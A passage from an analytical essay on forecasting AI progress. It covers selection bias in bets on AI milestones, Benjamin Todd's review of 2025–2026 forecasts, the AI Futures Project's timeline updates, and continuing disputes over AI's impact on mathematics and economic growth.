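The people who take a bet are also unrepresentative of forecasters in general. Suppose forecasters' credences in a milestone range evenly from 10 to 70 percent, and the average, 40 percent, is correct. If a bet has an implied probability of 25 percent, only the most skeptical quarter of forecasters will want the no side. On average, they expect to lose 17.5 percent of such bets, but they will lose 40 percent. Someone who sees only the bets might wrongly conclude that forecasters in general were too skeptical.

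When a bet's odds imply a high probability, only the most confident believers in fast progress take the yes side. Miles Brundage had to be about 91 percent confident to expect to break even in his bet against Gary Marcus, so if he loses, more moderate believers could still be right.

Early concessions add to the skew. Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt all conceded bets they had not strictly lost. In the example of 100 bets, suppose that halfway through, the no side concedes 20 open bets that the yes side has a 90 percent chance of winning. The yes side then leads 45 to 0, although the no side would have won about two of the conceded bets. Yes bettors seldom have as good a reason to give up early, because a breakthrough could still come on the last day.

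Counting only bets whose original deadlines have passed avoids the problem of timing. Three well-documented bets on AI's abilities qualify: the 2026 version of Barnett and Besiroglu's benchmark bet, Christiano and Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet, and Alexander's bet with Vitor on image generators. The yes side won all three, but that is a small sample, and the 2025 Olympiad medals helped decide two of them.

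### How other forecasts have done

Forecasting panels offer a broader check, because the organizers choose the questions and people on all sides answer them. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own for LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

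| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
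| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
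| Large effects on output or employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that someone who had taken the leaders' predictions for the next six months and expected them to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

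Todd's review has some of the same skew as the bets, because he published it in October 2026 and many of the forecasts are for the end of the year. By October, a forecast could already have been proved too low, but not too high. His own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the leading companies, may turn out to be too high. However, the timing can't explain the gap between his FrontierMath forecast of 32 percent and the actual score of 94 percent, or why forecasts for the end of 2025 were also too low.

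Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score has just doubled from 2 to 4 percent, a similar advance later might take it from 10 to 20 percent, rather than from 10 to 12.

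Hanson's argument about priors makes these results relevant to the bets. Superforecasters and people in the AI industry can each claim that their own background is the better guide. The industry's background has been the better guide to AI's abilities so far. The cautious majority has been right about output and employment, and Todd agreed with them.

#### The AI Futures Project's updates

Many readers thought the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario was absurdly fast. In it, the largest AI company earns at a rate of $38 billion a year by September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. But overall, Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario predicted.

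The project's forecasts moved three times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) considered when AI companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than he had estimated. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the project's timelines had shortened only slightly.

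In the much larger November update, all the authors came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. METR had guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later.

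This update shows how far informed forecasters have moved, but it doesn't prove them right. It also depends heavily on METR's estimate, which had a wide range. The low end of that range was a 1.3-fold acceleration. If AI accounted for 80 percent of that, its contribution would be only about 1.2-fold by the same measure.

All three changes were toward shorter timelines. If readers could have predicted that direction, the authors should already have shortened their timelines, because a Bayesian can't expect new evidence to shift a credence in a particular direction. But three random changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is only a weak sign that the group had been updating too slowly.

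### Whether the two sides have moved closer

Some forecasters who used to disagree about what AI can do in mathematics now largely agree. Litt told Besiroglu in 2025 that AI would probably be doing high-quality research within a couple of decades, and he now expects AI to surpass people in most or all of mathematics soon. He changed his view because AI had produced results in a field where he could judge them himself.

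People agree about a milestone once AI has clearly reached it, but they may still disagree about the next one. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, noted that forecasters still predicted 2035 for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis one week before Alpöge announced his. OpenAI had released its solution to another Millennium Prize problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, only two months earlier.

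Forecasters still draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Within a day of OpenAI publishing Astra's ten solutions, Alpöge had reproduced five of them with Anthropic's Fable, a model that was already publicly available. Gary Marcus took this as proof that OpenAI had exaggerated Astra's importance. Mowshowitz concluded that the older models were better than people had realized. Both may be right, but Marcus's point doesn't support longer timelines, because if Fable could already solve these problems, AI had acquired the ability earlier than the announcement suggested.

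Mathematicians still disagree about how much of their work AI can do. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* quotes Andreas Thom, whose earlier research was part of the background to one of Astra's results. He thought the AI's solution was clever but said the new concepts came from people who studied the proof afterward. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard found that the best models explain the easy parts of an argument at length and hurry through the hard ones.

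#### The economic dispute

The evidence has narrowed the disagreement about growth much less. Both sides expected the economy to look fairly normal in 2026, so a normal year hardly favors either. Suppose a forecaster gives explosive growth by 2033 a 30 percent chance, and thinks an ordinary 2026 was 95 percent likely if that growth is coming and certain if it isn't. An ordinary 2026 should then lower their estimate only to 29 percent.

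New AI abilities don't settle the dispute either, because Moll and Imas's doubts are about what happens after an explosion in capabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) similarly separate AI's capabilities from their effects. They warned that readers who had moved toward their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood that view. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is not enough to refute it. They also see little room for a compromise between their view and *AI 2027*.

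Economists who expect bottlenecks now have some support from mathematics. AI produces proofs faster than people can absorb them, and Bryna Kra, a mathematician at Northwestern University, told The Washington Post that a proof nobody understands does not become part of the literature. But Thom and his colleague Gábor Kun quickly published a paper that simplified and extended Astra's result. The need for human understanding delayed that result by weeks at most, and someone who expects fast growth might also expect AI to help explain proofs.

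Revenue may be the most useful evidence in the near term, because it depends on both what AI can do and whether businesses pay for it. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year, only about a third of 1 percent of US output, and some of that came from other countries. If this revenue doubled every year, it would reach a tenth of today's US output by 2031, two years before the deadline of the August 2026 growth bet. But revenue is not the same as added output, since customers may be spending less on other software or on employees. Economists and technologists would also disagree about how long the doubling could last.
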